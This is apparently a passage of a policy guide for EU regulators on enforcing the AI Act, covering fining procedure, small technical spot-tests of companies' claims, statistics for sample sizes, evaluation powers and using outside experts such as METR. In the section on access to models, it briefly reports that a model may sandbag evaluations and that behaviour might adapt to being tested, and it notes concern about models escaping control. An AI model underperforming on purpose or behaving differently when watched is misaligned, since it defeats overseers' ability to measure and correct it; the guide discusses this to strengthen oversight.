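The EU now has a procedure for fining developers of general-purpose AI models. It is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026. National authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems will use their own procedures. For model providers, a case can go through these steps:

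1. The Commission investigates. It can demand information or access to the model before it opens formal proceedings.
2. In urgent cases it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, and may even keep a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and the provider must appear at first sight to have broken the Act.
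3. The Commission opens proceedings.
4. It sends the provider its preliminary findings.
5. The provider may ask to see the Commission's file, which it cannot do before this point.
6. The provider replies in writing. The Commission must allow at least 21 days.
7. The Commission imposes a fine, or closes the case if it finds no grounds for one.

A generalist could help establish part of the case for interim measures, for example by showing that a provider never carried out a required risk assessment. But the Commission also needs evidence that the model itself poses a risk of serious damage, and a missing assessment provides very little of that.

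Providers replying to the Commission can have less time than Snap had. Snap took 28 days to answer the ICO's provisional findings in writing and another 19 to produce its new DPIA. It then sent a further legal argument after the deadline, which the ICO still considered. The Commission may ignore late submissions, although a provider can request an extension before the deadline if it gives reasons.

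The regulation also limits the reply to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words. Annexes do not count toward the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. A small team could therefore still receive more technical material than it can check.

The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. The Commission can ask further questions in writing, but lawyers usually polish written answers. An executive who has to explain in person how the same wrong rating got into four documents has less time to prepare each reply. A hearing is therefore useful to the regulator as well as the company, especially in a dispute about what staff knew or decided.

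Access to the file gives a well-funded provider an advantage. The provider receives the documents that the Commission mentions in its findings, with other parties' secrets redacted. The outside lawyers, economists and technical experts it hires can normally read the remaining documents unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers, but may not share them with the provider's staff. A company could assign more specialists to one case than the Commission can. Findings based on contradictions in the provider's own documents are likely to survive this scrutiny better than those based on a disputed measurement.

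The Commission can still fine a provider that corrects its risk assessment after receiving the preliminary findings, much as the AEPD punished Aena over a programme that the company had already stopped. The Commission has five years from the day the breach ends to impose a fine. Formal steps such as a request for documents restart that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. The Commission can also accept binding commitments and close the case, which is closer to what happened with Snap. By early December 2026 it had not fined any model provider, so there was no precedent for which option it would choose.

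## Small technical tests of what the file claims

A spot technical check is a small test of one claim in the file, made on the system itself. It is needed because even a careful reader can approve an entry in a risk assessment when the company invented the trial behind it. Some of these checks require only an account and a few clicks, so an authority without engineers can do them alone.

### Turning a sentence into a test

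The imaginary hiring company wrote that a recruiter reviews every rejection. An official can open a trial account as a customer, enter 20 invented applicants and reject them all without opening any of their applications. If the software sends the rejections, it does not enforce the review. The company may reply that its customers review applicants anyway, but then it has to show that they do.

One counterexample is enough here because the company wrote "every", but a claim about a tendency takes more cases to test. Suppose the company also wrote that career breaks don't affect the ranking. The official can write 40 pairs of CVs with the same qualifications and total experience, and put a two-year gap in one CV of each pair. Suppose the software then scores both CVs equally in ten pairs and ranks the CV with the gap lower in 22 of the other 30. If gaps had no effect, a result at least this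 unfavourable to the CVs with gaps would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The test is therefore good evidence against the claim, though it doesn't show how many real applicants lost a job.

| Claim | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe goods are rare on the marketplace | Buy goods as an ordinary customer and send them to a laboratory | Many fail |
| The chatbot adapts its answers to teenagers | Ask the same questions from accounts with different ages | Teenagers get the same answers as adults |
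| The app records location only during shifts | Record what the phone transmits after a shift | The phone still sends its location |
| The software misreads 1% of identity documents | Submit 100 documents with known contents | Four or more errors |

Before testing, the official should write down the exact claim, the product version, the number of cases and what will count as a failure. A company can rightly object if the authority kept testing until something went wrong, or decided afterwards which answers counted as failures.

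Market surveillance authorities have the legal power to run such tests. Article 14 of the EU's general market surveillance law lets them acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them (take them apart to learn how they work). The AI Act also lets them do this remotely.

### Chargers and baby toys from Temu

The European Commission used this method against Temu, a Chinese online marketplace. It hired an independent testing organisation to buy goods from the site while posing as an ordinary customer. In July 2025 it concluded that shoppers were very likely to find illegal products there (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2025). In May 2026 it fined the company €200 million.

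The offence was a poor risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had based its 2024 assessment on general information about online retail, without specific evidence about its own service. A lawyer could find that fault by reading the assessment, but could not establish from reading alone that Temu had underestimated the risk. The purchases helped to show that it had. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity because they contained too much of a harmful chemical or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child.

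The Commission's announcement doesn't include sample sizes, exact failure rates or the testers' method for selecting chargers. If they picked suspicious-looking ones, the failure rate would be higher than for chargers on Temu in general. The Commission had other evidence, including data from customs and market surveillance authorities that showed high rates of non-compliance in the same categories. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had published its own tests in February 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, reports that some toys contained up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, which may damage the reproductive system. The agreement among these testers is good evidence that unsafe goods were easy to find on Temu. It doesn't establish what share of the goods was unsafe, because all of the testers may have chosen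 products they expected to be unsafe.

Temu called the fine disproportionate and told Jahangir's publication that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. Its systems may have changed, but that would not alter the finding that the 2024 assessment was inadequate when Temu wrote it.

In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the fault. Temu must now analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its safeguards work. It has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

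In a separate case, the European Commission preliminarily found the safeguards themselves ineffective on 17 November 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Temu requires sellers to supply test reports for only a very small share of products and often doesn't check them, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). It had also classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk without giving them priority in physical checks. An official could test part of this by opening a seller's account, listing a toy without a test report and withdrawing the listing before anyone buys the toy.

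The Temu fine came nearly 19 months after the case opened. A regulator can buy and test a few chargers much faster than that, so a cheap test doesn't necessarily lead to a quick decision.

### What the Glovo courier app transmitted

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery platform in Italy, €5 million. Part of the case began with outside researchers at Tracking Exposed, which later became Reversing.Works. The group became interested in 2019, when some Glovo couriers in Turin lost access to their accounts after joining a protest, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders*.

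The researchers posed as a courier and ran the Glovo app on a modified version of Android, which let them observe what the app did in the background. They also recorded the data it sent over the internet. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, which the researchers wrote, reports that the app tracked couriers outside working hours and sent data about them to undisclosed companies.

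The Garante was already investigating Foodinho because of press reports about a courier who died in a road accident during a delivery in October 2022. Foodinho had closed his account, and its system had automatically sent him a message saying so. Inspectors from a specialised unit of Italy's finance police visited the company twice. After the Garante received a report about the app in July 2023, probably from the activists, inspectors returned for two more days.

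They looked at the app's backend, the company servers that the app exchanges data with. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records that Foodinho sent couriers' email addresses, phone numbers and identification numbers to Braze, a messaging company. Two other services, mParticle and Firebase, received the identification numbers, and Firebase also received details of the couriers' phones. Foodinho conceded that these companies' software components, which it had built into the app, could also transmit other data.

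Foodinho maintained that it tracked couriers only during shifts they had booked, but it admitted that Google Maps, which was built into the app, collected their position at other times. It said this data reached its systems but was not used. The Garante found that the app tracked couriers even when they had closed it and that this continued until August 2023, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*.

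Several of the inspectors' other checks took little technical skill:

- They clicked the link to the privacy notice on the couriers' login page, and it did not open.
- They watched an employee use a live map of couriers, which covered any city in the world where Glovo operated. Foodinho later argued that the platform did not display data about couriers in other countries.
- They had an employee count the accounts that the company had deactivated in 2022 and got 6,369. Foodinho relied on an expert's report to show that people were meaningfully involved in such decisions, but conceded that the report had used a lower average number of deactivations than the inspectors found.

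A test should be able to support a company's account as well as contradict it, and one check did support Foodinho's. The data that the app exchanged with the servers included a "rating" for each courier, which Foodinho's representatives at first could not explain. They later said it was left over from an old version and had the same value, 4.5, for everyone. The inspectors called up the data and saw 4.5, though that doesn't prove that every courier had the same value.

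Foodinho wrote a DPIA for its facial recognition system but argued that it did not need one for its other processing of couriers' data, because it neither automated decisions nor profiled couriers. It completed a DPIA on location tracking and its scoring system only in early 2024, after the Garante notified it of the alleged breaches. Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* lists breaches of many GDPR articles under the fine, including Article 35, so we can't tell how much of it was for the missing DPIA. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the Garante also ordered the company to display an icon when the phone's location tracking is active and to switch tracking off when the app is in the background.

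The researchers describe this kind of analysis as quite expensive. They had already done it when the inspectors arrived in July, so the inspectors could go straight to the data flows in question. A small authority can save a lot of work by inviting such reports from universities, unions and consumer groups and then repeating the key observation itself. The researchers want legal protection for people who take apps apart in this way, since outsiders lack an authority's investigative powers.

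### AI recruitment tools in the UK

Britain's ICO audited consenting suppliers of AI recruitment tools and published the results in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part. In June 2025 it announced more scrutiny of automated decisions in recruitment.

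The published findings describe the tools' features and the companies' practices but include no error rates measured by the ICO itself. An official with a demonstration account could find a discriminatory filter by opening the search menu. The guessed characteristics are a subtler problem, because a company that uses them to check its own tool for bias may mistakenly find little or none.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job, and a tool shortlists 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. The impact ratio, the measure used in New York's bias audits, is 0.60. If the company guesses gender from names and gets 20 percent of each group wrong, the people it labels as women are 80 percent women and 20 percent men. The tool then appears to shortlist 34 percent of women and 46 percent of men, and the ratio rises to 0.74 although the tool has not changed. An official who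 submits invented CVs avoids this error because the official decides each applicant's gender.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a company writes that its software misreads 1 percent of identity documents. An official submits 100 documents and the software misreads two. That is twice the claimed rate, but it could easily be bad luck. The official needs to decide before the test how many errors are too many.

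If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of exactly *k* errors in *n* trials is:

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials go wrong. With a true rate of 1 percent and 100 trials, the chance is 36.6 percent for no errors, 37.0 percent for one, 18.5 percent for two and 6.1 percent for three. These add up to about 98 percent, so an official who rejects the claim at four or more errors will wrongly reject a true claim about 2 percent of the time. If the true rate is 5 percent, the official will correctly reject the claim about 74 percent of the time.

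| True error rate | 100 trials, reject at 4 or more errors | 300 trials, reject at 8 or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the claim is true) | 2% | 1% |
| 2% | 14% | 25% |
| 3% | 35% | 68% |
| 5% | 74% | 98% |
| 10% | 99% | over 99% |

Each percentage is the chance that the official rejects the claim. A hundred trials will usually expose a gross exaggeration but often miss a modest one. A company whose software makes twice as many errors as it claims will pass 86 percent of the time, so the authority should never say that a pass confirms the claimed rate.

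A 2 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a claim also accumulates across tests. If an authority tests 20 companies whose claims are all true, it has about a 31 percent chance of rejecting at least one. It is fairer to respond to four errors with a second test on new cases, and to take legal action only if the company fails that test too.

Sometimes the software makes no errors at all. As with a sample of files in which no faults turn up, the official can then set an upper limit on the true rate, usually the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

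(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is approximately *p* = 3/*n*. If 100 trials produce no errors, the upper limit is therefore about 3 percent, which is three times the company's claim of 1 percent. Supporting that claim would take about 300 trials without an error.

All these figures hold only if the trials resemble the cases behind the company's claim. If the company measured its error rate on clear scans and the official submits crumpled photographs, four errors don't contradict the claim. But if customers mostly send photographs, the errors may show that the company measured the wrong thing. The trials must also differ from each other. Asking a chatbot one question 100 times measures how often it fails on that question, and asking ten questions ten times each provides far less evidence than asking 100 different questions.

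### Harms too rare for a small test

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000. An official who holds 100 ordinary conversations with it has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the chatbot has a million conversations a day, about 100 of them contain such advice. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the official would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. A computer can run them, but someone has to judge the answers, which takes 250 hours at 30 seconds each.

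Testing the safeguard under conditions in which it should work is more practical. If the company relies on a filter that blocks certain requests, the official can submit 100 such requests and count how many get through. If five do, and the company's records show that one conversation in 500 contains such a request, harmful answers occur in roughly one conversation in 10,000. With only 100 trials, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one in 30,000 to one in 4,400. The estimate also depends on how closely the official's requests resemble those of real users, and on the company's own count of how common such requests are.

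Small tests work only for dangers that somebody has thought of. They also fail where the harm depends on a rare combination of circumstances, or where nobody can safely or lawfully produce it, such as a medical device failing in a patient. For those risks the authority has to rely on the developer's reasoning, expert review and reports from actual use.

### Testing the version in use

A test applies only to the version that the official used. Foodinho, for example, suspended its facial recognition feature in July 2022 because of software faults, and then switched it back on in stages. It was active for 3.28 percent of couriers in early February 2023 and for 32.61 percent by mid-March. If Foodinho picked the couriers at random, an official with one test account would have had about a 3 percent chance of encountering the feature in early February. The location tracking ended in August 2023,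 so an official who first tested for it in September would probably have missed that fault.

Many AI products run on another company's model, which the supplier can update without the product's version number changing. The official should therefore record the date, country, account type and settings as well as the version, save screenshots and the data, and repeat some of the early trials at the end. If the answers differ, the product may have changed during the test.

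A company may also treat a tester differently from a customer. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An authority that asks the developer for a special demonstration account makes this easy, so it should run at least part of the test through an ordinary account opened without notice.

### Powers to examine code and models

Some claims cannot be tested from outside. Article 74(13) of the AI Act lets a market surveillance authority see the source code of a high-risk system, but only under certain conditions. The authority must give reasons, need the code to assess whether the system complies with the law, and have either exhausted the tests and checks it could make with the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. Even an inconclusive small test is therefore useful, because the authority can cite it when asking for the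 code. Authorities will have little occasion to ask before December 2027, when the first high-risk duties begin.

For general-purpose models, the Commission may carry out evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the Member States. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a model either to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. Its request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

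Under Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can demand access to the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. It can also demand access to the source code and the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It may ask for everything that the provider's own employees can use, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. The provider must not impose limits that seriously impede the work. The Commission can also order the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do where this is necessary to protect the evaluation.

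As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92. In a compliance case, it must first request information from the model provider, and it sent such requests to providers in August. It could go directly to an evaluation only if it were investigating a systemic risk.

### How much access is worth having

The case for deep access is strongest for the largest models. Most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers through a programming interface (API). *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, argues that such tests can miss systemic risks. It cites the evaluation organisation METR, which wrote in 2025 that its test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". A model that sandbags deliberately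 performs worse than it can, which would make it seem less dangerous than it is. Running more tests of the same kind would not solve this, because the model could underperform in all of them.

Uuk also wants evaluators to test each model with and without its safeguards. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may lack the knowledge, or it may have a filter that someone could remove. The final regulation doesn't explicitly mention versions without safeguards, but employee-level access would probably cover them if the provider's staff use them. He also argues that a provider able to watch the tests through logging could adapt the model's behaviour to them.

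The arguments against access to source code are stronger for national authorities. The law firm CMS, which advises companies, considers such access disproportionate in almost every case. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, CMS points out that the code may be enormous and change continuously, and that most of the authorities, which include Greece's recycling agency, would find it too difficult to interpret. CMS would reserve access for extreme cases in which a company refuses all cooperation.

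The practical objection is sound. Code would also often be the wrong thing to read, since a machine learning system's behaviour depends largely on its weights and training data. An authority with no engineers would learn more from 100 well-chosen trials. But refusal to cooperate is too narrow a condition for requesting code. A company can answer every letter while its product does something that only the code can explain, and the Act requires only that the authority needs the code and has tried the other methods.

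Deep access also creates risks for the provider. Someone who stole a copy of a model's weights could run the model without paying and remove its safeguards, so the authority should inspect the weights on the provider's premises if it cannot protect a copy. Switching off logging leaves the provider without its own record of the tests, which makes a mistaken finding harder to challenge. The evaluators should therefore keep a complete log and disclose the relevant parts if they rely on the result.

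Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to test products for national authorities, develop new methods and give independent technical advice. The article sets no deadline, and the Commission appears not to have published any designation by early December 2026. For now, a national authority whose staff lack the skills to run a test has to find someone else to run it.

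## Borrowing outside experts

Some questions about a file need a specialist, for example whether a company designed its fairness trial well enough to detect unfairness. An authority without engineers can borrow specialists from several places.

| Source | Speed | Cost to the authority | Independence from developers | Access to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing expert panel | Weeks, if the right member is free | Fees for the days worked | Good if members have no current ties | Whatever the authority can obtain |
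| Contractor | Slow for the first contract, faster afterwards | Market price | Depends on its other clients | Whatever the authority can obtain |
| Shared public laboratory | Fast if it has spare capacity | Low, since several authorities share it | Good | Whatever the authority can obtain |
| Another agency | Fast if an agreement already exists | Low | Good | Whatever the authority can obtain |
| Evaluator already working inside the developer | Fast, and it may already know the answer | Often nothing | Weak, because the developer can end the access | Deepest |

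The experts who know most about a company's system are often those who depend on the company for access.

### The AI Act's scientific panel

The AI Act's standing panel has the maximum of 60 members, who serve two-year terms. Most work in academia, according to the European Commission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) reports that the Commission opened the call for applicants on 16 June 2025 and announced the members almost a year later, on 1 June 2026.

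A national authority that wants the panel's help applies to the AI Office and must explain why the request is necessary and proportionate. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the AI Office has two weeks to decide, and it considers how busy the panel is and whether other countries need it. The two weeks start only once the request is complete, so a badly prepared one can take much longer. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission appoints two contributors and a rapporteur to lead the work. The regulation sets no deadline for their answer.

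The panel would be busy if national authorities used it regularly. Two requests a year from each of the 27 Member States would create 162 assignments, or nearly three for every member, on top of the work for the AI Office. The members' skills may also not match national needs. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for expertise in general-purpose AI. It listed discrimination and risk assessment methods, which would help with hiring software, but not knowledge of particular products such as lifts or medical devices. The panel works mainly in English, so some authorities will have to translate the file first.

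Member States may have to pay for this help. Since the 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council, the fee has been the rate the Commission pays the same experts. If that were €500 a day, three experts working five days each would cost €7,500. An authority could buy several such opinions a year for less than an engineer's salary. But a staff engineer would also notice when a file needed a specialist, which a visiting expert cannot do.

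The AI Office can reclaim the full cost of supervision, including staff and technical resources, from a company that has broken the rules. Member States can give their own authorities a similar right. The authority then bears the cost of an expert mainly when the expert finds nothing wrong, which gives it a reason to prefer experts who find faults. It should agree the fee in advance and pay it whatever the result.

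The panel has published little so far. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about AI models escaping their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves AI. As of early December, it does not appear to have published an opinion on any particular file. National authorities have had little reason to ask for one, since the high-risk duties have not begun.

### Experts appointed to evaluate a model

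The European Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, lets it choose them from applicants to a public call, from a standing list built from such a call, directly from the scientific panel, or through public procurement. Using a standing list or the panel lets the Commission skip a new selection procedure in urgent cases.

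Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. The expert must file a declaration of interest and remain independent throughout the appointment.

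The Commission only has to take these ties into account, so it can appoint someone who worked for a rival of the company under evaluation. The rule for panel members is stricter on current ties. The call required that they have no job or contract with an AI provider when they apply or during their term, and they must declare relevant interests from the past five years.

A provider may object to an expert in writing and give reasons. The objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. This high bar stops a provider from delaying an evaluation by objecting to every expert. The provider can still raise the same objection in court if the Commission later fines it.

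Experts must also protect the information they see. The Commission has to assess their information security before appointing them and can dismiss them if it becomes inadequate. Even specialists in AI safety face attacks. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May other attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and has since spent more on security. A university researcher working alone would probably be easier to attack.

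### Contractors, laboratories and other agencies

Contractors are well suited to narrow questions with measurable answers. For example, the organisation that bought and tested chargers from Temu for the Commission did not need access to Temu's internal systems. Contracts work less well when the authority cannot describe what it wants, because it also cannot tell whether it got it. A framework contract, which fixes prices and terms for later orders, lets an authority ask small questions without running a new tender each time.

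The Commission's Joint Research Centre has a laboratory, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, that helps the Commission supervise large online platforms. National AI authorities will have no comparable laboratory at EU level until the Commission designates the testing structures that the AI Act requires.

Data protection authorities can turn to the Support Pool of Experts, which the European Data Protection Board set up to bring in specialists for particular projects. Its published work includes a checklist for auditing AI systems and a report on privacy risks in language models. Officials at many authorities can use documents like these to prepare questions, but the documents don't show whether a particular company's DPIA is right.

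Another public agency may already employ the experts a regulator needs. In the Netherlands, the health inspectorate has asked RIVM, the national public health institute, to examine medical device manufacturers' technical files. The inspectorate has the enforcement powers and relies on RIVM for scientific judgement. An AI authority could make a similar arrangement with a statistics office or a metrology institute, whose staff know how to judge a test even if they have never seen the product.

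An arrangement to borrow experts works only if officials use it. New York City's consumer department had one with the city's technology office, but department staff judged possible violations without consulting that office. When an AI system falls under the exclusive supervision of the EU's AI Office, a national authority can refer a suspected breach to the AI Office, which has up to four months to announce whether it will act.

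### What METR found inside Anthropic

In its public August 2026 risk report on its models, the AI company Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

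The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

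METR made this judgement during a much larger study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team's time adds up to roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

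An official without engineering training could have found part of what METR found, because comparing the public and private versions would have shown that one was more confident than the other. Calculating the 1.97 and judging whether the indicator measured the right thing took more skill. A regulator with the power to demand the private version could therefore begin the comparison itself and give the expert only the technical part.

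An earlier review shows what an expert reader adds when a report's conclusion may be right but its evidence is poor. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to the sample size, the questions' wording and detail, and the assumption that people can estimate such effects accurately. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had given it the survey questions, some results of internal monitoring and an internal review of the report. A generalist could have asked how many people answered, but it took experience of similar research to know that people answer such surveys unreliably.

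### What evaluators may see and publish

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's November findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

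METR has worked with Anthropic on several different terms within a few months. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to the model, along with benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe a lighter review for METR, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

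In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give METR employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Six METR staff get this access, according to Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

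| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR's check of Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model through an API, and selected information | Could review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
| METR's review of the misalignment section | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact |
| METR's study of research acceleration | Extensive internal data, the private risk report and interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this |
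| Anthropic's October terms for METR | Employee-like access for six people | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's November terms | Whatever falls within each evaluator's agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms are stronger on access, because OpenAI's evaluators work within a scope that the company has agreed. But OpenAI has given four organisations access, and they may disagree with each other and are less likely to all be lost at once. Both companies can redact, and even a right to redact only confidential information can let them remove most of the reasoning, since the best evidence about an AI company's research is usually confidential.

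A public authority can use a redacted report as a reason to investigate, but it should not base a decision on evidence it has never seen. The company could contest that evidence, and the authority would be unable to explain it. A private agreement between a company and its evaluator doesn't limit the Commission's power to demand documents from the company. The Commission could use METR's table of undisclosed evidence as a list of what to request. The AI Office can then keep the originals confidential while its own experts examine them.

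OpenAI can ask for a delay in publication, so a regulator with a legal deadline cannot count on having the report in time. Even a prompt report describes the models as they were on a particular date. METR (2026) based its published summary about Claude Mythos 5.2 on observations from 23 September, more than six weeks before the summary appeared, and referred readers to its later assessment for a fuller picture.

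### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Few people have studied advanced AI models from inside the companies that build them, and most who have are connected to those companies in some way. METR, for example, provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, but it also acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Before appointing METR to evaluate an Anthropic model, the Commission would have to consider METR's unpaid agreements with Anthropic from the past year.

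SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

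The essay appeared in September, before METR criticised the August report. That criticism is some evidence that social ties don't stop METR from contradicting Anthropic, although nobody can see which criticisms it might have softened or left out. The argument about authority is harder to answer. METR can publish a finding but cannot order Anthropic to act on it, and it would lose its main source of evidence if the company ended its access. A regulator with legal powers can supply what METR lacks, so it makes sense to treat METR as a witness rather than a substitute for the regulator.

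The scientific panel has prompted a similar dispute. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in its submission *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies have spent so much on universities and think tanks that the Commission cannot manage the resulting conflicts of interest. It warns that companies will successfully challenge decisions based on the advice of a panel that is not objectively impartial. An article in Tech Policy Press replies that the best experts often have research grants or testing contracts from industry, but that this need not be a problem if enough members have no such ties and the panel as a whole is impartial.

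The second argument is reasonable for a vote of all 60 members, but a request from a national authority goes to only three of them. If 15 members had ties to industry and the Commission chose the three without considering those ties, at least one of the three would have them in about 59 percent of cases. The balance of the whole panel therefore does little to protect the company or the public in a particular case.

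The authority can use several simple safeguards against bias. It can ask each expert about ties to the company, its main competitors and any organisation campaigning against it, since an expert may be biased for or against the company. It can let an expert with past industry ties explain how a system works and have someone else judge whether it is safe enough. It can also ask two experts the same question separately and publish their disagreements. Strictly excluding experts with ties is worth the loss of knowledge when an expert's personal judgement will decide the case, but it matters less for a test that someone else can repeat.

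### What the authority must still do itself

An expert can answer only the question the authority asks. An expert asked "Is this hiring software fair?" will probably write a long essay. It is better to ask whether the trial of 500 rejected applicants would have revealed recruiters approving bad rejections, and what result would have revealed it. An official who has read the file carefully can write this question without knowing the answer.

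METR's review of Anthropic shows how much the wording of a regulator's question matters. A regulator that asked only whether the July models were dangerous would have heard that the risk was low. To learn about the early warning threshold, it would also have had to ask whether the company had followed its own safety policy.

The authority also has to understand how certain an expert's answer is. Bot Mutiny reports METR's headline estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but adds that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark index gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models. Different choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. If an official wrote "twice as fast" in a decision without the range, the company could easily object. It helps to ask every expert for a range as well as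 a best estimate, and for the evidence that would change their mind.

Sometimes no expert can give a firm answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies for loss-of-control risk. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to test. An authority can still require the company to state a precise claim and disclose the evidence for it. It should avoid paying an expert for a confident opinion and recording that opinion as a measurement.

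The decision belongs to the authority. Whether a remaining risk is acceptable depends on the law and on how much harm society should tolerate for a product's benefits, and machine learning specialists have no special expertise in either. The official who signs should be able to explain in their own words what the expert examined and concluded, and why the law requires the resulting decision. Otherwise the expert's approval may provide no more assurance than QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case did.

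## Handing the check to a notified body

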